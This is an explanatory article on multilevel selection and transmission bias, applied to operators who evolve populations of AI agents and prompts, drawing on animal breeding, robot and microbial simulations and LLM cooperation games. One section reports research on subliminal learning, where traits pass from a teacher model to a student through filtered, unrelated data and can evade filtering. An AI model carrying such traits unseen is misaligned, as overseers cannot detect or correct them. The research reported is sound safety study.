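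The two sides partly meant different things by Hamilton's rule. Nowak and colleagues objected to a version with fixed costs and benefits, while their critics defended a version that estimates them by fitting a straight line to the data. The fitted version always gives the right direction of change. Queller sees much of the dispute as a choice between exact but complicated models and simple rules that cover many cases approximately.

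Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, 68 of which discussed the equivalence. Of these, 12 affirmed it without qualification and 3 rejected it. The other 53 accepted it only in certain cases, or accepted the mathematics but not the claim that both methods explain the same thing. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain, but unqualified agreement and rejection both appear to be minority positions.

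A newer proposal would replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits an individual with the help it receives. Wild and West reply that this counts some offspring twice, once for the individual that gives the help and once for the one that receives it. An operator who gives both a helper and its teammate full credit for the same completed task makes a similar mistake.

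### When effects don't add up

Van Veelen's dissent matters more in practice than most of the debate. He agrees that the two methods match when each agent's help makes the same difference regardless of how many others help. But sometimes an agent's help makes a difference only if enough others help too.

Suppose agents work in random pairs. An agent that helps loses one copy, and each agent gains three copies if both help but none if only one does. If 20% of the population helps, a helper gains 0.6 copies on average and loses one, so helping declines. If half the population helps, the average gain is 1.5 copies, so helping spreads. Helping spreads whenever more than a third of the population helps, even though random pairing keeps relatedness at zero.

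Fitting Hamilton's rule to this population gives a cost of 0.4 copies in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The rule still gives the right direction each time, but its "cost" depends on how common helping is. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen adds a separate term for the interaction. With an average helpers' share of p̄, selection favors helping in this example if

3 × [(1 − r) × p̄ + r] > 1

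With r = 0, this gives the threshold of one third. With r = 1, helping spreads from any starting share. Pairing copies of the same template therefore lets helping spread even when it is so rare that random pairing would eliminate it.

Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that neither fitted rule predicts the outcome, and neither does the Price equation. The advantage of van Veelen's version is that its costs and benefits can describe how the interaction works.

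### Differences between teams that the teams did not cause

The two-level equation can show selection between teams even if an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves. Suppose agents that run the tests before submitting leave 3 copies each and the others leave 1, whatever team they are on. Of two teams of four, one has three agents with the habit and the other has one. The habit's share rises by 0.25, and the between-team term accounts for 0.0625 of that 0.25 because the first team leaves more copies. But moving an agent to the other team would not change how many copies it leaves.

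Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed a remedy, contextual analysis, in 1987, and the philosopher Samir Okasha later examined its strengths and limits. It fits each individual's number of copies to two quantities at once:

w = constant + β₁ × own trait + β₂ × team's average trait

Contextual analysis finds group selection only if β₂ differs from zero, meaning that the team's average affects how often agents with the same trait value are copied. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used this method to test whether the average mating aggression in a male's local pool helped explain his reproductive success after accounting for his own aggression.

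| Population | Effect of own trait (β₁) | Effect of team average (β₂) | Between-team term in the Price equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers in teams X and Y | −1 | +6 | +0.104 |
| Agents that run tests, no team effect | +2 | 0 | +0.063 |
| The same agents, with each team leaving eight copies | +2.13 | −2.13 | 0 |

In the second row, contextual analysis correctly finds no team effect. In the last row, the disagreement is reversed. Both teams leave the same number of copies, so the between-team term is zero. But an agent with the habit leaves 2.4 copies if three of the team's four members have it and 4 if it is the only one. Because its teammates affect its success, β₂ is not zero. Whether this counts as group selection depends on how group selection is defined.

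Like the selection gradient, contextual analysis can mislead if it leaves out a cause. If the operator gives the most helpful team the easiest tasks, β₂ will include the effect of the tasks. The operator can check for this by assigning agents and tasks to teams at random and then comparing agents of the same type.

### Which disputes affect a designer's choice

The spread of helpers can be described as either kin selection or group selection, and the helpers in teams X and Y leave the same copies either way. An operator also doesn't need to decide whether Hamilton's rule "holds". Van Veelen thinks even biologists' attempts to test this are misguided, since some version of the rule fits any data. Frank notes that evolutionary algorithms already divide populations into groups on the model of group selection.

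The argument between Wynne-Edwards and his critics matters in practice because scoring a team's result is not enough to favor helpers if each team then refills its own places according to its members' individual scores. The operator also has to let better teams leave more copies, and keep teams different from one another when they re-form. The answer to van Veelen's question about thresholds affects how many helpers a new population needs at the start, or whether to form each team from a single template. Contextual analysis can show whether a successful team is worth copying as a team. If its members would do equally well elsewhere, the operator can copy them individually without testing whole teams.

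Biologists also disagree about how to count a group's success. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* distinguishes models that follow individuals within groups from models that define a group's success as its ability to reproduce as a group. In an example of Okasha's that Gardner retells, one group leaves twelve offspring in four groups of three, and another leaves twelve in three groups of four. They are equal if one counts individuals, but the first is ahead if one counts groups. Gardner would weight all descendants by their expected long-term contribution to the population, which gives the same answer whether one counts individuals or groups. An operator who gives every team an equal chance to be copied, whatever its size, gives each agent in a small team more weight than each agent in a large one. Teams could then gain by splitting, even if the smaller teams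 did no better work.

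## What happened when whole groups were selected?

Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, tried to solve the problem by breeding instead. His experiment is the best-known attempt to select whole groups, and later experiments with quail, simulated robots and simulated microbes help explain why it worked so well.

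### Hens in family cages

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns that Muir began to select in 1982. He put hens with the same father in a shared cage, left their beaks intact, and either bred from the whole family or rejected all of it. An unselected control line had about as many breeders, and its hens lived in single cages.

| Selected line, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
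|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Eggs per hen rose by 160%, mostly because the hens lived longer. At the old laying rate, a hen that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. Mortality ended close to the 9.1% of the control hens, which had no cage mates to attack them, so sharing a cage can have caused few deaths by then. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

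The control hens lived alone, so they can't be used to estimate how many unselected hens would have died in a shared cage in generation 6. The fall from 68% is a comparison of one line in different years, so better feed or housing may have contributed, but it seems unlikely that either explains most of a drop that large.

### Did Muir also breed from the best individual layers?

Much of the experiment's fame comes from a second line of hens. In ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each nine-hen cage. Wilson says that after several generations the hens were so aggressive that a photograph of one cage shows only three survivors. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* gives the same account.

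Muir's abstract mentions no such line, only the family-selected hens and the unselected control. A companion paper by Craig and Muir (1996), with the same main title, compares those two stocks with a commercial strain. Wilson's article also includes an interview in which Muir explains that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. That would have made it hard to pick the best layer in each cage.

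The story has some basis. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) cites Muir's 1996 paper and another companion paper, on beak-related deaths and feathering, for the claim that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. Most likely, though, the aggressive hens in the story were the commercial strain. According to Muir, egg companies had moved their hens into single cages to record each bird's eggs. If so, these hens came from a program that never measured how a bird treated its cage mates, not one that picked the winner of every cage.

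Muir's doctoral work is closer to the popular version. He kept flour beetles in groups with little food and selected the ones that survived. He recalls that they evolved to grow faster, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

### Quail with and without relatives

Muir called his method group selection, but the blog post *Productive chickens* (2013) objects that researchers had first proposed the method as kin selection and that the hens in each cage were close relatives. Because they were related, the experiment cannot separate the effects of group selection from those of kin selection.

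In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues varied only how closely cage mates were related. They kept two lines of Japanese quail, with 16 birds to a cage. Cage mates all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. In both lines, the researchers selected individual birds for their weight at 43 days, counting a bird that died earlier as weighing zero. New chicks hatched every three weeks, and the researchers called each hatch a mini-generation, about a fifth of a full generation.

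Weight rose by 1.30 grams per mini-generation in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the random ones. The random-cage estimate has a standard error of 0.40, so the true gain there could easily be zero. This makes the tenfold ratio very uncertain, but there is little doubt that the lines differed. In the later hatches, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died, compared with 8.5% in random cages.

To see why kinship mattered, let D be the effect of a quail's genes on its own weight, and M their effect on the weight of each cage mate. Muir and colleagues estimated a variance of 24.6 for D, a variance of 1.04 for M and a covariance of −1.2, so genes that made a bird heavier tended to make its cage mates lighter. The effect on any one cage mate is small, but each bird has 15 of them. The total effect of a bird's genes on the weight of its cage is

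T = D + 15 × M

Selection on a bird's own weight improves the cage only as far as own weight covaries with T. Among unrelated birds, that covariance is

Var(D) + 15 × Cov(D, M) = 24.6 − 18 = 6.6

The harm that a bird does to others nearly cancels its own gain. Half-siblings share a quarter of their genetic differences, so a bird with harmful genes tends to live with birds that do the same harm to it. Its own weight then partly reflects its own M, which adds

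¼ × [15 × Cov(D, M) + 225 × Var(M)] = ¼ × (−18 + 234) = 54

The covariance rises to 60.6, about nine times as much, although the rule still ranks individual birds.

The selection rule strengthened the effect further. It estimated each bird's genetic value from its own weight and its relatives' weights, and in the family cages the relatives were also the cage mates. Muir and colleagues calculate that each cage mate's weight counted about 0.23 times as much as the bird's own, so the weights of all 15 cage mates together counted about three and a half times as much as the bird's own.

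The same estimates explain why, in the first generations, the hens' offspring improved by more than their selected parents' advantage, which the ordinary breeder's equation does not allow. For the quail, the variance of T is 222.6, while the variance of weight among birds in random cages is only about 165. Social effects can therefore make the inherited variation available to selection larger than the variation in individual birds' weights.

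In a companion experiment, the researchers estimated D and M separately for each bird and selected on the total. Weight rose by 0.52 grams per mini-generation, significantly less than in the family cages. Muir and colleagues note that D and M are hard to estimate reliably. An operator of AI agents may likewise do better by grouping copies of the same agent in a team than by trying to estimate each agent's effect on the others.

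### Robots in identical and mixed teams

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) varied team makeup and the level of selection in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*. They simulated 100 teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to a wall. Robots in identical teams all had the same controller, a small neural network, while those in mixed teams had ten different ones. Parents left offspring in proportion to either their own scores or their team's total. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each task, for 300 generations per run.

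| Task | Who earned the points | Best teams | Effect of the level of selection in mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens, which one robot can push | The robot that pushed the token | Mixed, with individual selection | Team selection did much worse |
| Large tokens, which need two robots | Every member of the team | Identical | No significant difference |
| Both kinds of token | The robot for small tokens, every member for large ones | Identical | Similar team scores, but individual selection favored small tokens |

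In identical teams, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task. All ten robots in such a team carry the same controller, so the controller's individual scores add up to the team's score.

Individual selection in mixed teams did best on the first task because it tried more controllers. A population of mixed teams contained 1,000 different controllers, while a population of teams of identical robots contained only 100, each running in ten robots at once. When Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of population the same number of controllers and tests, the advantage disappeared.

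On the second task, the best teams of identical robots scored up to 70% higher than the mixed ones, partly because a robot in a mixed team earned the same points whether it pushed or not. But when the researchers equalized the number of controllers and gave points only to the robots that pushed, teams of identical robots still did better. Robots in mixed teams had to coordinate with nine different partners, who changed every generation.

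In the third task, a robot that cooperated to push a large token had less time to collect small tokens for itself. Waibel and colleagues first evolved mixed teams under individual selection and gave the points for each large token only to the robots that pushed it. After 300 generations, these teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. They then divided the points for large tokens among all ten team members. Within 200 generations, the teams were collecting a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and their total score had fallen.

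Mixed teams under team selection did badly for a different reason. The procedure created each new robot by picking two good teams, taking a random member from each and combining their controllers. A poor controller in a good team therefore had the same chance of being chosen as its better teammates, and no new team inherited the combination that had made an old one successful. Muir similarly writes that, in animals, group selection with randomly formed groups "does not work very well".

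None of these tasks rewarded specialization. A team that needs a coder and a checker might do worse with ten identical agents, unless the agents can take on different roles. Waibel and colleagues also did not test teams of partial relatives, like the hen families.

### Why good microbial communities can have poor offspring

Some useful products need two species of microbe, so a biologist may want to breed the whole community. Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, simulated 100 communities, each containing a Helper species and a Manufacturer species. The Helper breaks down waste and releases a substance that the Manufacturer needs. The Manufacturer diverts part of its potential growth to making a product. Manufacturers that divert less grow faster, so they take over within a community, while selection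 between communities should favor the ones whose Manufacturers divert more.

Each new community started with about 100 units of cells and doubled in size about six times. The simulated experimenter then ranked the communities by total product, split the best one into 60 or 70 new communities, and filled the remaining places from the next best. Production fell to zero when the experimenter chose communities at random. Choosing the best stopped the decline but barely raised production.

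The rankings mostly reflected luck. A community's output depended on how many cells it started with, the ratio of the two species, and how much of their resources its Manufacturers put into making the product. Only the last of these passed reliably to offspring communities. The other two varied by chance because the experimenter divided each community by pipette, and a sample meant to hold 100 cells may hold anywhere from 70 to 130. In one cycle the researchers examined, the winner's Manufacturers put less into the product than the median. The community won because it started with more cells than usual and a high share of Helpers.

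Three changes made selection work better:

- A cell sorter gave every new community the same amount of each species. Production then rose almost to its theoretical maximum, but fixing only the total or only the ratio was not enough.
- A longer growth period let communities with a poor start catch up, because the lucky ones ran out of nutrients first.
- The experimenter split each of the ten best communities into ten new ones. This gave good communities with bad luck a chance to reproduce, and production improved somewhat. Choosing only the best two did not help.

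The last result depends on the amount of noise. Once the cell sorter had removed most of it, concentrating on the very best community worked better. An operator who copies teams of agents faces similar noise from the tasks each team receives and the mix of roles it starts with. Giving every team the same tasks and the same mix of roles would remove most of that noise, as the cell sorter did.

Experiments with living communities have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, a meta-analysis, found a positive effect in eight of 13 experiments, but the average effect did not differ significantly from zero. Selection worked better when no microbes moved between communities. Many experiments also lacked a control with randomly chosen communities. This control matters because selection that only holds production steady may be preventing a collapse, as Xie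 and colleagues' simulation shows.

*Artificially selecting microbial communities* points out that the genes in an animal's body mostly keep their proportions as it grows, whereas the lineages in a community compete, so the community's composition has changed by the time it reproduces. Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, simulate a method that tracks which species each community contains and regularly reshuffles them into new combinations.

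### Users who imitate better-paid peers

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, the 512 users copied individual peers, so whole groups were never selected. Groups mattered only because they affected what each user earned. Users differed in their language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and in whether they told it to be Collective or Selfish. Each model had written its strategies in advance as short programs, which then played 20-round games in random groups of four or 64. Willis and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations.

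In the public goods game, the group doubles every contribution and divides the result equally. In the common pool game, users harvest a shared resource that recovers only if enough of them hold back. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes, and nobody does otherwise. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% is the highest.

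| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for the collective risk game is no better than the other results for large groups, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores about 24% under the game's rules.

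Willis and colleagues think group selection probably sustained the Collective attitude in groups of four. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users, which almost never happens in groups of 64. The gains in these all-Collective groups can outweigh what Collective users lose in mixed groups.

One of their checks fits this explanation poorly. They had each user play only four games per generation, because more games would average out lucky groupings, which they describe as the signal group selection acts on. But raising the number to 16 hardly changed the share of Collective users in groups of four, which was 40%, 19% and 54%.

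How much a user gains on average from its own cooperation may matter more. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Many strategies also cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round, and a single user can affect whether that threshold is met far more easily in a group of four than in a group of 64. Part of this effect would still count as selection between groups in the two-level equation.

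With drift alone, half the users would be Collective on average. Only the common pool game with groups of four ended with more than half, so in the public goods game small groups weakened selection for selfishness without reversing it. The 91% welfare in the common pool game did not depend mainly on attitude, because about 84% of users there had chosen Gemini, whose strategies kept welfare high in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes.

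The collective risk game differed because a group can have too many cooperators. In a group of four, two contributors are enough to reach the threshold. They receive 2 points each and the other two receive 3, for a total of 10. If all four contribute, each receives 2, for a total of 8. Collective strategies tended to contribute even when the group had already reached the threshold. This reduced the advantage of uniformly Collective groups and meant that a Selfish user among Collective users could earn more without putting the benefit at risk.

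The agents in these games cannot communicate or recognize one another, and the simulation leaves out users' brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Willis and colleagues therefore treat their results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

### When group selection worked, and what it cost

Selection for group performance worked best among relatives or exact copies. It did little for quail assigned to cages at random and was inefficient in mixed robot teams. In the microbe simulations, even a group that reproduced as a unit had to pass on whatever made it successful for selection to work. Group selection had no advantage on the robots' first task, where no robot needed help.

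The most direct drawback of selecting whole teams of identical agents is that an operator can test fewer designs. With enough computing for 1,000 agents per round, an operator can test 1,000 different agents individually, but only 100 designs in teams of ten. Each design gets ten times as much testing, which helps if scores are noisy. Waibel and colleagues recommend using many teams, each made up of identical agents, so that the population does not settle too early on a mediocre design.

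Selecting whole families also reduces genetic variation, because few families contribute to the next generation and useful genes disappear by chance. Muir and colleagues expected a compromise to do nearly as well, in which breeders rank individual birds by their own performance plus a fraction of each cage mate's. The fraction could be a fifth if the cage mates were half-siblings, but would have to be about four fifths if they were unrelated.

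Group selection can work quickly, as the hens show, but it can be hard to fit into an existing breeding program. Ellen (2009), in *Genetics of survival in cannibalistic laying hens*, considers it impossible in commercial breeding, because breeders house candidates alone to record their eggs. Muir disagrees, and says one company that selected families in shared cages became the largest egg producer in the United States. Ellen's alternative was to keep candidates in single cages and choose them by how well their full siblings survived together. Mortality was 10% lower than in a control line after one generation, but there was no significant effect in the second, perhaps because of conditions in the henhouse. An operator of AI agents can use exact copies instead of siblings, testing a team of copies of each design and then copying the designs whose teams do best.

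Animals bred for harmony within their own group may also fare badly outside it. Muir recalls that the pig-breeding company Newsham Hybrids quickly improved its animals' welfare through group selection. New owners later got rid of the group-selected pigs as "a bunch of pacifists" that lost their fights when mixed with other pigs.

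## How does copying itself change the population?

The best microbial communities often had poor offspring because dividing them by pipette changed what had made them successful. Those changes were random, but copying can also push a trait in one direction, regardless of the scores. If a language model tends to lengthen each prompt it rewrites, the average prompt gets longer even when short and long prompts are copied equally often. This is a transmission bias, and it is part of the transmission term in the Price equation.

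### How copies come to differ from their parents

In many systems, a language model rewrites the parent's prompt when an agent is copied. Pilgrim and colleagues told their model to rewrite each prompt "with variation" and allowed it to add or remove constraints, so it could introduce a habit that no agent had or drop one that every agent had. This rewriting may have raised accuracy even in their neutral control.

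An agent with a long history may pass on a summary of its memory instead of the full record. The summary might keep a general rule, such as "run the tests", and lose the exceptions to it. Inherited notes can also grow longer. *SkillZip* (2026) measured the written skills that agents keep and revise as they work. After five rounds of revision, repeated rules and narrow exceptions had expanded the skills to between 3.1 and 6.7 times their original length, depending on the benchmark.

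When a copy inherits code, a language model edits it. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), about 30% of the lines models added were identical to lines deleted earlier, and this share grew steadily in 118 of 121 runs. One possible reason is that the models are biased toward certain solutions and keep producing them after the search has discarded them.

A developer can also train a new model on the parent's outputs. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which each model learned from the previous one's output. Later models sometimes converged on the most likely outputs, and rare ones disappeared. This loss can remove the differences that selection needs, even if the average of a trait stays the same.

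### When selection and copying cancel

Suppose that agents with the habit of running the tests leave 1.5 copies for every copy that other agents leave. Each time the language model rewrites a prompt with this habit, there is a 20% chance that it drops the instruction. It never adds the instruction to a prompt that lacks it. The two terms, in percentage points, then depend on how common the habit is:

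| Share with the habit | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| 40% | +10.0 | −10.0 | 0 |
| 70% | +7.8 | −15.6 | −7.8 |
| 90% | +3.1 | −18.6 | −15.5 |

The share settles at 40%, whether it starts above or below that. If the operator stopped selecting, the share would fall by a fifth every round and reach about 4% after ten rounds.

In general, let agents with the habit leave k times as many copies as the others, and let u be the probability that a copy loses it. If the habit's share is p, its share among the copies before rewriting is kp / (1 + (k − 1)p). Rewriting leaves a fraction 1 − u of that. Setting the result equal to p gives the share at which the terms cancel:

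**p = 1 − u × k / (k − 1)**

Doubling the habit's advantage, from half an extra copy to one, raises the final share from 40% to 60%. Halving the loss instead, from 20% to 10%, raises the share to 70%. As long as 20% of the copies lose the habit, the share can't exceed 80%, however strong selection becomes.

If u is above 1 − 1/k, the habit disappears even though selection favors it in every round. A similar limit in evolutionary theory is the error threshold, the mutation rate beyond which a population loses its genetic information. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) uses a simplified model in which the original type reaches this limit when its advantage over its mutants falls to zero. In the example, this happens at a loss of one third, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

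A population may never reach such a balance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that a finite set of types that mutate into one another settles into a stable mix. He does not expect this of AI systems that design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent, and a lineage essentially never returns to an earlier program. Current coding agents seem less extreme because they often restore deleted lines, though they may still never reproduce a whole earlier program.

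### Where repeated rewriting leads

Perez and colleagues measured drift without selection by having language models play the telephone game. A model received a human-written text and passed its version to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 steps. The researchers instructed the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination, and measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

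To find where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

A line with intercept I and slope s predicts a text's average end value from its starting value. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the average toward I / (1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if texts that start at 0 end at 0.3 on average, and texts that start at 1 end at 0.5, then I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the position is 0.375 and the strength is 0.8.

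Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and nearly all texts soon contained almost no toxicity. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The result of a single step often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

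For the two Llama 3 models, the fitted position may describe few actual texts, because positivity ended up clustered around two values and a straight line can give only one. Stories may also change unevenly along a chain. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports bursts of change separated by stable periods, while some words, such as "magic", persisted almost throughout.

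The models in these chains are now old, and they rewrote texts rather than agents' prompts, so the directions of drift may not carry over. The effect of the instruction is more useful to an operator. Asking for "variation", as Pilgrim and colleagues did, allows much more drift than asking for a faithful paraphrase. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game that removes all instructions about accuracy to expose the model's own bias. To forecast the transmission term, however, an operator should run the chain with the exact instruction used to rewrite the agents.

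Such a chain might show that rewriting removes the testing habit from 20% of the prompts that have it and adds it to 5% of those that don't. If a share p of prompts has the habit, one round of rewriting changes that share to 0.05 + 0.75 × p, so without selection it settles at 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. If agents with the habit leave 1.5 times as many copies as the others, the share settles at 50%. An operator who found the habit in half the agents could then attribute only 30 of those 50 percentage points to selection, because rewriting alone would produce the other 20.

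### Cooperation over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which players take turns donating. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors could give any part of their holdings to a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors saw how their partner had recently treated others, and no two agents met twice. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and final scores and were told to modify those strategies to create their own.

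The researchers ran ten generations, five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose substantially in three of the five runs. In the first generation of those three runs, agents donated 50% to 54% of their holdings, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. With GPT-4o, wealth declined slightly in all five. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

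Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the difference: Claude's agents may have started out more generous, their strategies may have punished free riders better, or the model may have made strategies more generous when it modified them, which would be a transmission bias. In the best runs, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

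The same rise can come from different combinations of selection and transmission. Suppose the average agent donates 50%. If the survivors donate 52% and the new agents 58%, the next average is 55%, with 2 points from selection and 3 from transmission. If the survivors donate 56% and the new agents 54%, the average is again 55%, but selection adds 6 points and transmission subtracts 1.

Even a record of every donation would not isolate the bias in rewriting, because agents respond to what their partners have done. An agent with the same strategy gives more in a generous population than in a stingy one. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing new agents against a fixed set of partners, but they did not do this or run a control with randomly chosen survivors. The new agents also knew the rules and the goal, so a more generous strategy could come from reasoning about how to reach that goal, from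 a general tendency of the model, or both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on a parent model's outputs can acquire traits that no reader would find in those outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", which starts as the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. The student often names the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

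Some of the signal can lie in how often particular numbers appear. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Filtering the training data may therefore not remove an unwanted trait from a lineage of models. If the parent has the trait and the student does not, Δz is −1. Subliminal learning moves Δz closer to zero, so a hitchhiking trait can stay in the lineage even if nobody passed it on deliberately. Subliminal learning does not affect agents that inherit only a prompt, because copying them does not involve training a new model.

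However, the effect often fails to appear, and it depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student given full training, in which all its parameters could change, named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained through the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, named it 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that full training needs far more data to produce the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it with full training in a small model. These results conflict with the earlier conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect disappears with full training.

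Transfer also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. An operator who tests a copy under a prompt different from its training prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Transfer between different models is usually much weaker. When Tang and colleagues used the same Pythia model as teacher and student, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an exception in which transfer occurs through the way models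 represent words and works just as well between separately trained models.

Complicated traits may transfer less easily. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked in only one of four models, and it did not transfer the claim that AI is superior to humans.

### Code that grows without doing anything

Copying can also favor traits that help an agent's copies survive the process itself. The oldest candidate comes from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, often by swapping branches between two programs. The programs tend to fill up with inert code, which does not affect their results. Lecture slides titled *GP & Bloat* list several explanations:

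- **Hitchhiking.** Inert code sits next to useful code and spreads with it.
- **Defense against crossover.** Most swaps damage a program, but a swap that lands in inert code does no harm. Programs with more inert code therefore have more working offspring.
- **Removal bias.** A program keeps working only if the removed branch lies inside the inert part, which limits its size. The branch that replaces it can be any size, so working offspring are longer on average.
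- **More long solutions.** There are many more long programs than short ones that achieve a given result, so a search that keeps equally good programs will drift toward length.

The defense explanation is disputed. Tackett argued against it because a less destructive way of combining programs did not reduce growth. Soule's tests on three problems supported defense as one cause of growth, but it could not explain all of the growth. Removal bias also occurred.

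Whether inert code protects a program depends on how copying errors arise. Suppose a program has ten working instructions and each copy changes one instruction at random. Every change hits a working instruction, but adding 90 inert instructions reduces that to a tenth of changes. If each instruction instead has its own 1% chance of changing, the ten working ones all survive about 90% of the time, however much inert code surrounds them. Likewise, filler might protect a prompt if the language model makes one edit per copy, but not if it rewrites every line.

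Evolved prompts and code tend to grow. *ESPO* (2026) found that GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving prompts, produced prompts that were less accurate than those of a competing method and 1.87 times as long on average. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts kept growing on two of three tasks after performance had largely leveled off. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that language models write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the code perform worse.

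Some of the added text does nothing. By the tenth generation, one of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents had a strategy that included a rule to donate more in the last 14% of rounds. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so this rule never took effect.

But length can grow even if it protects nothing, because a language model may add more than it removes. *ESPO* attributes the growth to an optimizer that responds to each remaining error by adding another rule. Selection for length also seems weak in *CodeEvolve* (2025), the one case with figures, where the correlations between a program's score and its number of lines were −0.09, 0.17 and 0.33 on three problems. Designers can limit growth through either term of the Price equation. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes a system that prompts the model for shorter code and also considers length when choosing which programs survive.

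### Survival of the flattest

A lineage's growth depends on how many copies each agent leaves and how many of those copies still work. Suppose one prompt leaves three copies per round, but rewriting ruins half of them, while another leaves two, of which 90% still work. The first lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 per round and the second by 1.8, so after ten rounds the second lineage's size relative to the first has increased about sixfold. If gentler rewriting kept 90% of the first prompt's copies and 98% of the second's intact, the factors would be 2.7 and 1.96, and the first lineage would grow faster.

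Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this prediction with self-copying programs. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did it less harm.

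They called this "survival of the flattest". If height represents reproductive success and distance represents genetic difference, the fast program sits on a narrow peak, where most mutations lead steeply downhill, while the slow one sits on a low plateau. Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve:

long-run growth = height × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

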